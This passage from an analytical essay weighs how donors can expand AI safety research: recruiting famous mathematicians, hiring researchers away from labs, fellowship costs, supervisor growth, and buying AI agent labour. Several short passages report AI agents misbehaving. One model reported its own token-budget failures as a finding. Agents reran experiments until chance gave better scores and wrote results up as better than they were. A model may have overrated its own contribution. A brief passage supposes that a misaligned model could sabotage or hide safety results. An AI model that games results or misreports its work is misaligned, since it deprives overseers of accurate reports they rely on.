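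The most relevant example is Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who wrote in 2022 that it would take an absorbing technical problem to draw him into alignment. Commenters on his blog asked him what he would need, and Jan Leike of OpenAI then made him a serious offer. Aaronson agreed to work on alignment there for a year. While people were still discussing whom to approach, one noted that Aaronson had said he would provisionally take a year's leave for $500,000, a tenth of what Colbourn had in mind for Tao. Aaronson had known about alignment for a long time and worked in a neighbouring subject, which probably made his price much lower than a pure mathematician's. His case suggests starting with people who are already curious and asking them what they would need.

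Even if the mathematicians accepted, Yudkowsky expected that these famous newcomers wouldn't know where the real difficulties lay or be able to tell good work from bad, and that their funders couldn't tell either. Alignment doesn't offer the quick feedback of mathematics, where people find out fairly soon whether a proof is right and become famous for work that others can check.

This objection is more serious than the argument about motivation. Colbourn's panel could choose good people but still have trouble judging their work, and a fellow guaranteed $5 million would have little financial reason to keep working on the hardest part of the problem. Colbourn answered that nobody knows until someone tries, and admitted that fellows might instead find ways to make AI more capable. A trial would at least be inexpensive, because a declined invitation costs almost nothing and a two-week retreat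 costs far less than a year's contract.

Nobody seems to have made Tao a formal offer. In 2022 a user of the online forum LessWrong, P., drafted an email to Tao and asked other users for objections. Several thought it was too pushy. One warned that famous people have limited patience with such messages, so a clumsy attempt could spoil a better one. P. held the email back after hearing that someone better placed would soon contact Tao, and no result appeared in the discussion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had apparently already raised the subject with Tao, and had spoken on a podcast about one day assembling a team that included Tao.

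Before publishing the proposal, Colbourn also privately approached people and organisations that might have run the fellowship, but none took it up. The collapse of FTX then made it awkward to propose spending such sums, and by March 2023 Colbourn considered a worldwide halt to the development of very capable AI more urgent. Without a host, the fellowship was never offered to any mathematicians, so the proposal has not had a fair test.

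In the discussion of P.'s draft, one user suggested approaching young people who have done impressive technical work but are much less busy and famous than Tao. That seems a better use of a first $5 million. They have less to give up, and a funder could offer ten of them $500,000 each for a year to see who does well.

### Whether hiring people away slows the labs

A donor who pays a capability researcher to switch to safety research might value both the new safety work and the lab's loss of a researcher. If the donor thinks AI is advancing too fast, that loss could justify paying more than the safety research alone is worth.

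The usual objection to moving a researcher out of a capability job is that the lab will hire someone else. The amount of capability work lost then depends on how much less productive the replacement is and how long the search takes. If the replacement is 95 per cent as productive and the post stands empty for three months, the lab loses about 29 per cent of one researcher's work in the first year and 5 per cent in each later year. Labs pay about twenty times what an American postdoc earns, so they can expect plenty of applicants. An empty post also frees computing power for other experiments, which further reduces the loss.

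When a researcher leaves a capability job, the lab may hire a replacement from another lab, which then has a vacancy. After a few such moves, somebody usually comes in from a university, an ordinary technology company or a degree course, so the total amount of work on frontier models falls very little.

Even if a lab doesn't replace a researcher who leaves for safety work, the move helps safety research more than it slows capability research. If a third of the 11,000 employees at Olson's four labs do capability research, one departure removes about 0.03 per cent of them. Adding that person to a safety field of 1,000 enlarges it by 0.1 per cent, nearly four times as much. A donor should therefore judge an ordinary hire by the safety research it produces and count any slowdown in capability research as a small bonus.

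Outstanding researchers are harder to replace. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that lost one would lose a third of the insights from its large experiments, so it would pay heavily to keep them. A donor who outbid the lab would spend an amount on one person that might have paid for thirty ordinary lab researchers. The people whose departure would noticeably slow a lab are therefore the hardest for a donor to afford, unless they already want to leave.

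According to Benton, many safety researchers at the labs want to do what is right but fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. The same could happen in capability teams. If a nonprofit recruits the researchers who worry most about safety, fewer people remain at the lab to object when a manager wants to skip a test. This could matter more than the small amount of capability work the lab would lose.

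How much the fear of replacement matters depends on what one worried employee can achieve from inside. Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead to cut corners. An engineer who can delay a release or report a dangerous result may do more good by staying. Most engineers probably don't have that much influence, so for them the fear of replacement is a weak reason to stay. If someone nearly as good would soon take over their capability work, they add little by staying, and would add more at a nonprofit that can't fill its posts.

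### Whether paying people to leave rewards capability work

If nonprofits pay generously to hire people who leave labs, students may decide that the best way into safety is to work on capabilities first. A donor could then encourage the capabilities work it wanted people to leave.

Suppose a nonprofit pays new graduates $250,000 but offers $500,000 to anyone with two years' experience at a lab. A graduate who spends those two years at a lab earning $1 million a year earns $1.5 million more than one who goes straight to the nonprofit. If both then work at the nonprofit for five years on their original terms, the gap grows by another $1.25 million. The nonprofit's pay policy has nearly doubled the financial reward for going to the lab first, from $1.5 million to $2.75 million.

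The second part of that reward disappears if the nonprofit pays for skill instead of lab experience. The graduate who joined directly would then also earn $500,000 after two years, if they had learned as much. The lab would still offer the extra $1.5 million. The nonprofit would have to pay its existing staff more, which could cost a great deal if many of them are experienced.

Even a badly designed policy might do more good than harm. Suppose a nonprofit's policy brings 20 people from labs to safety research for four years each. Five of them would have gone straight into safety, but because of the policy they spent two years at a lab first. The field gains 60 years of work from the other 15 and loses ten from these five. Suppose five more people also join a lab because of the policy, planning to move to safety later, but never leave, and each would otherwise have done six years of safety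 work. The net gain is then only 20 years, a quarter of the 80 the nonprofit would count from its own payroll.

The people who never leave do the most damage in this example, and there might be many of them because the terms in the reservation-wage sum can change after someone joins a lab. A person who planned to stay for two years may, at the end of them, have unvested shares worth far more than expected, friends on the team and a project to finish. *U* and *A* have then grown, and *M* may have shrunk if the person has come to see the work as less dangerous. A career plan that depends on leaving later is therefore riskier than it looks.

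Replacing the shares researchers lose when they leave gives graduates a stronger incentive to join a capability lab first than offering a high salary does, because only people who took a job with shares can receive the payment. A donor could limit the payments to people who joined a lab before the scheme was announced, since the announcement can't affect a decision they had already made. This works best if the scheme runs only once, because if donors repeat it every few years, graduates will expect the next round and plan for it.

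Time at a lab can be useful preparation for safety work. METR needs people who understand how labs train and test frontier models, and few places outside the labs teach that. If an evaluator learned it during two years on a capability team, the safety field may recover some of what it lost in those years. A nonprofit has the most reason to pay extra for this kind of knowledge, and little reason to pay extra for general engineering skill gained in capability work, since people can acquire that elsewhere.

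## Training newcomers and finding people to supervise them

A donor who can't outbid the frontier labs for experienced researchers can pay to train new ones. People usually enter the field through a research fellowship, and an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026.

MATS runs the largest fellowship. For summer 2026, it offered each fellow 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online, with a research manager, housing, meals, travel, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. It then added an autumn programme and now runs three a year. Frontier labs train people too. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, for four months each, and gives them about $15,000 a month for computing. OpenAI began a pilot for outside researchers in September 2026.

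### How newcomers get a place

Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. At that rate, 2,000 places would mean about 67,000 applications, though from far fewer people, because most serious candidates apply to several programmes. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent more recently, according to the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by someone who runs a safety organisation.

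Applying takes a lot of work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), yeedrag, an unsuccessful applicant, recorded spending 22 hours on MATS alone: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test for one mentor. MATS also asked for two references.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS programme, according to MATS's analysis of its admissions (2026). A language model screened out people who clearly fell short and scored the rest on their research, technical and social skills. The best 600 or so could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list.

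The same analysis compared applications to earlier programmes with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. Scores on the coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them. The whole application explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the year. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, so the test may still be useful for rejecting applicants who can hardly program. Among the stronger candidates, however, luck seems to play a large part. Many of the people just below the cutoff would probably have done about as well as those just above it, and a programme with more places could take them.

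Yet some fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. One possible reason is a shortage of mentors. MATS hoped to add mentors and fellows for winter 2024–25 but fell short on both and took only 77 fellows. Another possible reason is that selectors would rather leave a place empty than admit someone below their high standard. Applications predict performance poorly, so a programme with spare mentors should at least try admitting a few people it would normally reject.

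### What former fellows do

MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 work on AI safety. He adds that 10 per cent have founded safety organisations or teams, such as the evaluation group Apollo Research.

An earlier MATS survey, in 2024, received replies from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46 per cent of the total. Of those who replied, 78 per cent were working on alignment, counting the 49 per cent who had a job or internship and the 29 per cent who were doing independent research. Independent research can mean anything from a well-funded project to living on a short grant while looking for a job. The true share for all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the people who didn't reply worked on safety, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. It is probably somewhat below 78 per cent, because people who have left the field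 have less reason to answer.

Results from other programmes are also hard to interpret. A rough check of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, also found that about 80 per cent worked in AI safety, but it relied on AI tools and quick judgements about which jobs qualified. About a fifth of the 647 had attended more than one fellowship, so adding up each programme's successes would count some people twice. Anthropic says that over 35 per cent of its past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at the company. This measure is stricter than "works on AI safety", but it leaves out fellows who found safety jobs elsewhere.

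Even a perfect count of alumni wouldn't show how many researchers a programme had added to the field. People who win a place against twenty others are able and already interested, and many would have found another way in. When MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A résumé or a reference helps someone get a particular job, but if an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken that job, the field hasn't grown.

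### The cost of an additional researcher

Suppose a programme spends $100,000 on each of 100 fellows. Sixty of them stay in safety research, and half of those 60 would have entered the field anyway. The programme has spent $10 million to add 30 researchers, or about $333,000 each. In general, an additional researcher costs

*c*/(*s* × *a*),

where *c* is the cost per fellow, *s* is the share who stay in safety research, and *a* is the share of those stayers who wouldn't have entered otherwise.

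The cost per fellow is the best documented of the three. Kidd puts it at $40,800 for each fellow MATS adds. Grants suggest a similar average. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $3.4 million for two programmes, and its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records another $2.4 million for the same two. If both programmes had 77 fellows, as the second did, Open Philanthropy alone paid about $37,000 per fellow.

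Hardly anyone has tried to measure *a*. The best attempt is a study of AI Safety Camp, a cheaper programme in which teams of newcomers work on a project for a few weeks. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, looked up 101 participants and found that 21 had published on AI or its safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp project. After excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, they counted eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

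From this they estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants become additional researchers, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. The estimate is uncertain. In their own survey, four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, which is 17 per cent of those who replied but only 1.6 per cent of all attendees. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and Yagudin had attended the camp, but Holton investigated independently.

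With no better figure available, we can use 38 per cent (8 out of 21) as an estimate of *a* at MATS. It may be too high, since MATS selects people who are already further along.

| Assumptions | Cost per fellow | Share who stay | Share of stayers who are additional | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | $100,000 | 60% | 50% | $333,000 |
| MATS, with the camp's share of additional researchers | $40,800 | 80% | 38% | $134,000 |
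| MATS, if no alumni who ignored the survey stayed | $40,800 | 36% | 38% | $298,000 |
| MATS, if nearly all would have entered anyway | $40,800 | 80% | 10% | $510,000 |

Even the last figure is about what METR pays one experienced researcher for a year, and the programme pays it only once. But METR gets someone who can work alone, while the fellowship produces a newcomer who still needs a salary and a supervisor. Holton and Yagudin point out that training is a bargain for a donor if a company or government pays the salary afterwards. If the same donor has to pay it, each new researcher competes with existing researchers for money.

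The table also leaves out the mentors' time. Suppose a lab researcher who receives $1 million a year spends one day a week for 12 weeks mentoring two fellows. That is six working days per fellow, worth about $26,000. Including that time would raise the cost of a MATS fellow by almost two thirds. MATS may not have to pay for it, but the mentor could have spent it on research.

An earlier attempt at such sums shows how much they can depend on assumptions. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and a companion study of programmes for professionals measured benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", each equal to a year's work by a research scientist of standard ability on making AI models hard to trick. The studies weighted other kinds of researcher and other subjects more or less heavily, and counted only research that a programme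 had caused.

By these models, the Atlas Fellowship for students spent $9 million to produce 43 research years, or about $209,000 each. A university student group produced research years for $7,000 each. A social event at a large machine-learning conference cost $5,200 and supposedly produced 150 research years, at $35 each. That price isn't believable. The estimate presumably includes slight changes to the work of many people who already had research jobs.

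The models also discounted research by 20 per cent for each year of delay, because early work can shape a young field. On that assumption, a research year now is worth six research years eight years later, when a student might be finishing a doctorate. The Center for AI Safety also considered the opposite view, that research becomes 20 per cent more valuable each year because later researchers will have better models to study. Someone who holds that view would value a research year now at less than a quarter of one eight years later. The choice between training students and helping professionals therefore depended largely on beliefs about how the value of research changes over time, which no data on alumni could settle. The center offered the results as a starting point for discussion.

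### Why employers take so few of them

MATS held its 23 interviews in late 2025, with hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits, think tanks and government. The interviewees attributed the preference for people who need little supervision to a lack of senior researchers, who can set a research direction and guide others. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse, whatever the organisation's budget.

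People who can work without much guidance are hard to recognise from an application, and a recruit who struggles takes up time the employer lacks. So employers rely mostly on recommendations from people they trust who have worked with the candidate. Ordinary academic references don't help much, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant. A newcomer who has never worked with anyone in the field can't get the right kind of reference without a fellowship, so fellowships have become long job interviews as well as training. But some employers told MATS that three months often isn't enough to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

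The interviews were not a survey, and MATS did not count how many employers held each view. As a training programme, MATS also has a stake in the subject, but it had little reason to invent this finding, which suggests that many of its trainees will struggle to find work.

Some large organisations had people able to supervise new staff but still couldn't hire, because their own management limited the number of posts. At frontier labs, the engineers who build safety measures into products usually come from elsewhere in the same company, because they need to know its systems, which nobody can learn on a fellowship.

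Most technical employers want people who can run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. But most expect to have more use for people who can start new ones within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Employers also increasingly want people who make other researchers more productive, for example by managing projects. If these forecasts are right, fellowships that train only fast experimenters are preparing people for jobs that may soon be scarcer.

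### How fast the number of supervisors can grow

Most future senior researchers will come from today's juniors, so having few supervisors now limits how many there can be later. Suppose, for illustration, that each senior researcher supervises two juniors for three years, 60 per cent of those juniors then become senior, and 10 per cent of senior researchers leave the field each year. These numbers are invented because nobody has published real ones.

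For every 100 senior researchers there are 200 juniors, and a third of them, about 67, finish each year. Forty become senior and ten existing senior researchers leave, so the number of senior researchers grows by 30 per cent. With *j* juniors per senior researcher, a share *p* who succeed, *T* years of training and a share *q* who leave, the yearly growth rate is roughly

*jp*/*T* − *q*.

If each senior researcher could supervise three juniors, the rate would rise to 50 per cent.

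Both rates are too high after the first year, because the juniors who finish in a given year started three years earlier, when there were fewer people to supervise them. The next table shows the model year by year, starting with 100 senior researchers and 200 juniors. In the last column, each senior researcher takes on a third junior at the start.

| Year | Senior researchers, two juniors each | Senior researchers, three juniors each |
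|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 130 | 130 |
| 2 | 157 | 157 |
| 3 | 181 | 241 |
| 4 | 239 | 311 |
| 5 | 288 | 369 |

Long-run growth is about 22 per cent a year if each supervisor has two juniors and 34 per cent if each has three. The first figure is close to McAleese's 21 per cent growth for the whole technical field, but the match is a coincidence because the inputs here are invented.

The third junior can't add to the number of senior researchers for two years, however much a donor spends. The extra juniors do some useful research in the meantime, but someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within two years should care much more about the senior researchers who already exist. At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20 per cent a year, a senior researcher who is ready in three years is worth about half as much as one today.

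### Which parts money can relieve

Money can pay for research managers, who help juniors plan their work, notice when they are stuck and keep projects on schedule. Senior researchers can then concentrate on scientific questions. MATS made this a formal role in London in 2024 and employed two people to do it, according to its retrospective on that spring's extension programme.

Suppose a manager costs $200,000 a year and lets four senior researchers each supervise three juniors instead of two. Each extra place then costs $50,000 a year, or $150,000 over three years. If 60 per cent of those juniors become senior, the managers have cost $250,000 per new senior researcher, on top of the juniors' pay. That would be cheap compared with hiring a similar researcher from a lab. Research managers are scarce too, but employers can look for them among project managers and scientists in other fields.

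The gain disappears if the juniors learn less. With three juniors each and only 40 per cent becoming senior, the formula gives 30 per cent again. Managers can protect a mentor's time but can't teach the judgement to choose promising questions and drop bad ones, which the employers MATS interviewed found hardest to develop. People seem to acquire this judgement by working on research for years and seeing what fails.

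Keeping senior researchers in the field works sooner. If 5 per cent left each year instead of 10, there would be 135 of them after one year instead of 130. Higher pay might achieve that, but employers would also have to give it to many people who would have stayed anyway. A donor could also pay for experienced people from outside to learn the field. MATS plans a one- or two-year residency for senior researchers, which might produce supervisors faster than training people straight from university. Four in ten respondents to its 2024 survey had no degree beyond a bachelor's.

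Paid work trials can improve hiring. Some employers told MATS that four-week trials would let them assess four or five times as many people as a full fellowship does, though the trials would produce little research. If a trial costs $20,000, five cost $100,000, a quarter of an experienced researcher's yearly pay. That is worth spending to avoid a bad hire who would take up a senior researcher's time for a year. But senior researchers also have to judge the trial work, and at two days per candidate, five trials take ten days of their scarce time. Many experienced candidates also can't leave a job for a four-week trial that might not lead to another job.

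Long selection processes already discourage such people. One applicant for a post running a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests and a trial. Employers could hire faster without being less careful by dropping tests that don't predict performance, as the MATS analysis recommends for its coding test, and by making an offer as soon as someone clearly good enough appears.

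Better references would cost very little. If every mentor described a fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence on the same form, employers could compare people they had never met. Programmes could also pass on the names of good applicants they had no room for. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts fellowships by how experienced applicants need to be, so rejected applicants can see where else to apply. These measures help employers find the best newcomers and make it more likely that a junior becomes senior. If better selection raised the share who succeed from 60 to 75 per cent, the model's simple growth rate would rise from 30 to 40 per cent, though again only after three years.

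### Whether the field needs more organisations instead

Some founders think the field has enough capable people and too few places for them to work. One early guess was that for every opening, two people could contribute within a month and twenty could within six months with training. On this view, funders should support many new organisations, even small and inexperienced ones. If half of them fail, their staff will have learned something and can join the others. Without these organisations, many of those people would not have worked on safety.

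Supporters of this view argue that new organisations needn't wait for experienced leaders, because people learn to lead by leading, and a young group can begin by repeating or extending other people's work until it has ideas of its own. Some evidence supports this. By mid-2024, people who had attended MATS between early 2022 and summer 2023 had founded Apollo Research, Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. In the model's terms, some juniors become senior in much less than three years. If two years were enough for everyone, the simple growth rate would be 50 per cent instead of 30.

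*AI safety undervalues founders* also gives figures suggesting that supervision is not the only limit. Applications to MATS are growing 2.2-fold a year from would-be mentors and 1.8-fold from would-be fellows, while the number of researchers working in the field grows only 1.25-fold. If the supply of mentors is growing faster than the supply of fellows, something else must be holding back employment. But mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than employing one. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, most mentors have another job, and each programme lasts about three months, so a lab researcher may gladly mentor every year without ever wanting to run an organisation.

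Whether a new organisation adds supervision depends on who starts it. If a senior researcher leaves a group where they supervised two juniors and then hires two, the field gains no supervision, though perhaps a better research plan. It does gain supervision if the founder is an independent researcher who previously supervised nobody, or a manager from another industry. According to the essay, researchers in the field enjoy more status than founders and organisers, which drives such people away. A donor could respond by paying founders well and funding them for longer than a few months at a time.

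Trainees' own difficulties partly fit this view. MATS found that during its winter 2023–24 programme, fellows came to see a lack of mentors and collaborators as less of an obstacle to a career in alignment, and a lack of funding as more of one. More organisations to pay them would help, as would faster decisions by the few people who assess grants.

In both accounts, the field needs more people who can take responsibility for others' work. The accounts differ mainly on how long it takes someone to become able to do this. A reasonable test would be to fund some small groups led by recent fellows and ask outside reviewers after a year or two whether the research is worth continuing. That would cost far less than funding the whole field on the assumption that either account is right.

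### Trainees who go into capability work

A fellowship also teaches skills that make people more useful to capability teams. In MATS's 2024 survey, only 1.4 per cent of alumni said they worked on capabilities. MATS later listed three people from its first four programmes who had said this. Two were on Anthropic's pretraining team, one of whom also did alignment work, and the third was helping safety start-ups. Across the nine fellowships, about 30 of the 647 alumni, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, though not necessarily on capabilities.

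These numbers are small, and some of those people would have joined a lab without a fellowship. Suppose a programme of 100 fellows adds 30 safety researchers and sends five extra people into capability work. One person increases the size of the safety field by about four times the percentage they would add to capability research at the largest labs, so those five offset only a little over one of the 30.

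The share could rise as programmes grow and select more for technical skill. One critic in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* said that half the fellows at the end of a recent MATS programme couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Mentors' average rating of MATS fellows has stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for several years, but those ratings mostly reflect research skill, so a fellow can score highly and still have no particular reason to turn down a better-paid capability job.

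Programmes can ask applicants what they think the risks are, and MATS scores how well their ideas fit its aims. But interested applicants will learn what to write, so what they do later is better evidence. Most people's employers are easy to look up, even for alumni who never answer a survey. A funder could require every fellowship to report where all its former fellows work after one, three and five years, with safety and capability teams listed separately.

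## Paying for AI labour instead of human researchers

A donor can also pay for research without hiring or training anyone by giving people who already work on safety a budget for AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running an experiment and choosing what to try next. Agents can start the same day, and employers don't have to raise salaries to get them.

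Access to a good public model is fairly cheap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) read and $40 per million written (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). An agent that read 200 million tokens and wrote 20 million during a project would cost $2,400. The experiments can cost more than the agent, because many involve training other models on rented chips.

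Somebody also has to choose a question worth studying, set up the task so that an agent can't score well by a trick, and check whether the results are right. This work takes the same judgement that employers already struggle to find. AI labour therefore relieves the shortage only if each finding takes less of these people's time than before.

### How much research AI does in late 2026

METR measures an AI model's abilities by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the best public models had reached 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

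The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. A reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

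A three-month research project takes one person about 500 hours. At METR's growth rate, it would be about 15 months before models had an even chance of completing a task that long, if a program could check the answer. Ordinary work is messier than tasks of that kind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of task that models could complete at an 80 per cent success rate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data showed, and 41 times as long as Google's showed. A 33-fold gap is about 18 months of progress at METR's rate, and Naam finds that the gap has been widening.

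METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on them. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is more direct evidence about safety work than any coding test, because designing evaluations is the kind of safety research METR does. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

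AI already does a good deal of the research inside Anthropic. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent.

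The 26 per cent figure is rough because of how Anthropic measured it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI shared the work, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation. Claude may have overrated its own contribution. A donor also can't infer from the figure how many researchers Anthropic could do without, since people still set and supervise the tasks that Claude leads.

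In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own work probably explains most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The estimate is also for capability research at a company with enormous computing power, so a safety nonprofit using the same models wouldn't necessarily get twice as much done.

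Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including planning research projects and analysing data. In October the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A person still had to find and correct every mistake, so meeting 65 per cent of the requirements isn't the same as doing 65 per cent of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

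Newer models did better in November, when Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. Inexperienced researchers have similar faults, but a supervisor who corrects them is also training future colleagues. Correcting an agent's work doesn't improve its later work unless someone writes the corrections into its instructions or uses them to train a later model.

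### Where agents can help with safety research

AI agents are most useful when they can tell whether an experiment has worked. They can do this in some safety research, such as testing a model's safeguards. An attack either gets a forbidden answer or doesn't, so agents can try thousands of attacks and a person only needs to look at the successful ones. Nobody has a comparably clear test for whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation they haven't foreseen. An agent can raise scores on a benchmark meant to approximate such a test, but a person has to decide whether the benchmark still measures the tendency to deceive.

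Safety research also has a problem that most other subjects don't. If a model had aims its developers didn't intend, it might deliberately do poor work or hide results when asked to study such aims. Reviewers would then have to look for sabotage as well as honest mistakes.

But many safety projects need little computing power. Anthropic says safety research usually needs much less than training a frontier model, according to IT之家. Where computing power isn't the limit, extra labour can speed up the research more.

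A donor could buy much more AI research if AI could also check it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for 12 weeks. People chose the topics and set the budgets, while the agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's. The agents reliably found errors when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents corrected claims of their own before publication.

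Most of those experiments used small language models, so an agent could rerun them and compare the numbers. Judging whether a study matters, or whether its conclusion follows, is harder to automate. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave agents whole projects, from the idea to the finished paper, and concluded that an automated reviewer couldn't be trusted on its own and that computing power wasn't the bottleneck. For now, a safety group can use agents to rerun experiments and look for bugs, but it still needs a person to decide whether to accept the results.

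### What one project costs

Few projects fully report both the AI's cost and the hours people spent. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) documents its computing budget, though its test concerned capability research. Owen and Bye gave two agents 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them for a new way to improve a model after its initial training. The agents had to match a recent paper they had never seen, in which human researchers had taught a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes.

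GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15 per cent of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both agents reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Their write-ups made the results look better than they were, so the researchers had to check everything.

The table shows the estimated cost of a similar project for a safety group. Only the chip time comes from the test. The other quantities are assumptions: $3 per chip-hour, the same amount of text as in the example above, and ten days for a researcher to set up the task and check the results. A researcher who costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, costs about $1,700 per working day.

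| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for experiments | 3,000 hours | $9,000 |
| Use of the AI model | 220 million tokens | $2,400 |
| Researcher's time | 10 days | $17,000 |
| **Total** | | **$28,400** |

The yearly cost of one researcher would pay for 14 such projects. But a donor would still need a researcher to spend 140 days on them, about 60 per cent of a working year.

A fair comparison leaves out the cost of chips, because a person running the same experiments would need them too. The agent and its supervision cost $19,400, about as much as eleven and a half days of a researcher's work. If the project would have taken a person 20 days and the agent's result is as good, the agent saves $14,600. If only one agent project in four were usable, then with chips included, each usable one would cost $113,600, compared with $43,000 for a person to do the work.

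The comparison also values a researcher's day at its salary cost. That makes sense if the employer can hire another such researcher at the same salary, which safety groups say they can't do. If the researcher could otherwise spend the day on work worth $5,000, ten days of supervision cost $50,000 and make up most of the total cost. A group that is short of senior people should therefore give agents work that is quick to check, even if other work would save more junior labour.

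Several things would make agents look better. Setting up a task takes less time when a group repeats it with small changes, and agents can work on several versions at once. Both agents tested were older than the models now on sale. But the table leaves out the time people spend learning to use agents well, and the harm if a false result gets past the reviewer. Owen and Bye don't say how long the original paper took its authors, so the 20 days is a guess.

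### Whether AI replaces researchers or makes good ones scarcer

If AI can do a safety researcher's whole job, a donor can turn money into research by buying more computing power, and the shortage of people stops mattering. If AI does only part of the job, it makes people who can do the rest more productive. Employers may then compete harder for them and pay them more.

As an example, take a researcher who spends 30 per cent of a project choosing the question and judging the results, and 70 per cent carrying out the work. Agents take over the 70 per cent, but checking them adds 20 per cent of the original time. The project now needs half as much of the researcher's time, so the researcher can finish twice as many. In general, output is multiplied by

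1/(*j* + *k*),

where *j* is the share of the original time that goes on judgement and *k* is the extra checking as a share of that time. With no extra checking, output would rise 3.3-fold. If checking took as long as the work the agents had replaced, there would be no gain at all.

Doubling each researcher's output doesn't necessarily make researchers scarcer. If a thousand researchers can each complete two projects a year instead of one, funders who want 1,500 projects a year need only 750 researchers, while funders who want 4,000 projects need 2,000. Demand for researchers rises only if demand for research grows faster than output per researcher. That seems likely in AI safety, at least while large funders report having more promising projects than people to run them.

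The evidence from late 2026 fits the second prediction better. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Expertise was therefore worth more with an agent, although most of those people weren't doing research.

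Humans may not keep their advantage in judgement for long. Anthropic also compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which project to start, but the improvement took only five months. A donor who commits money for ten years assuming that AI will always need senior supervisors could easily be wrong.

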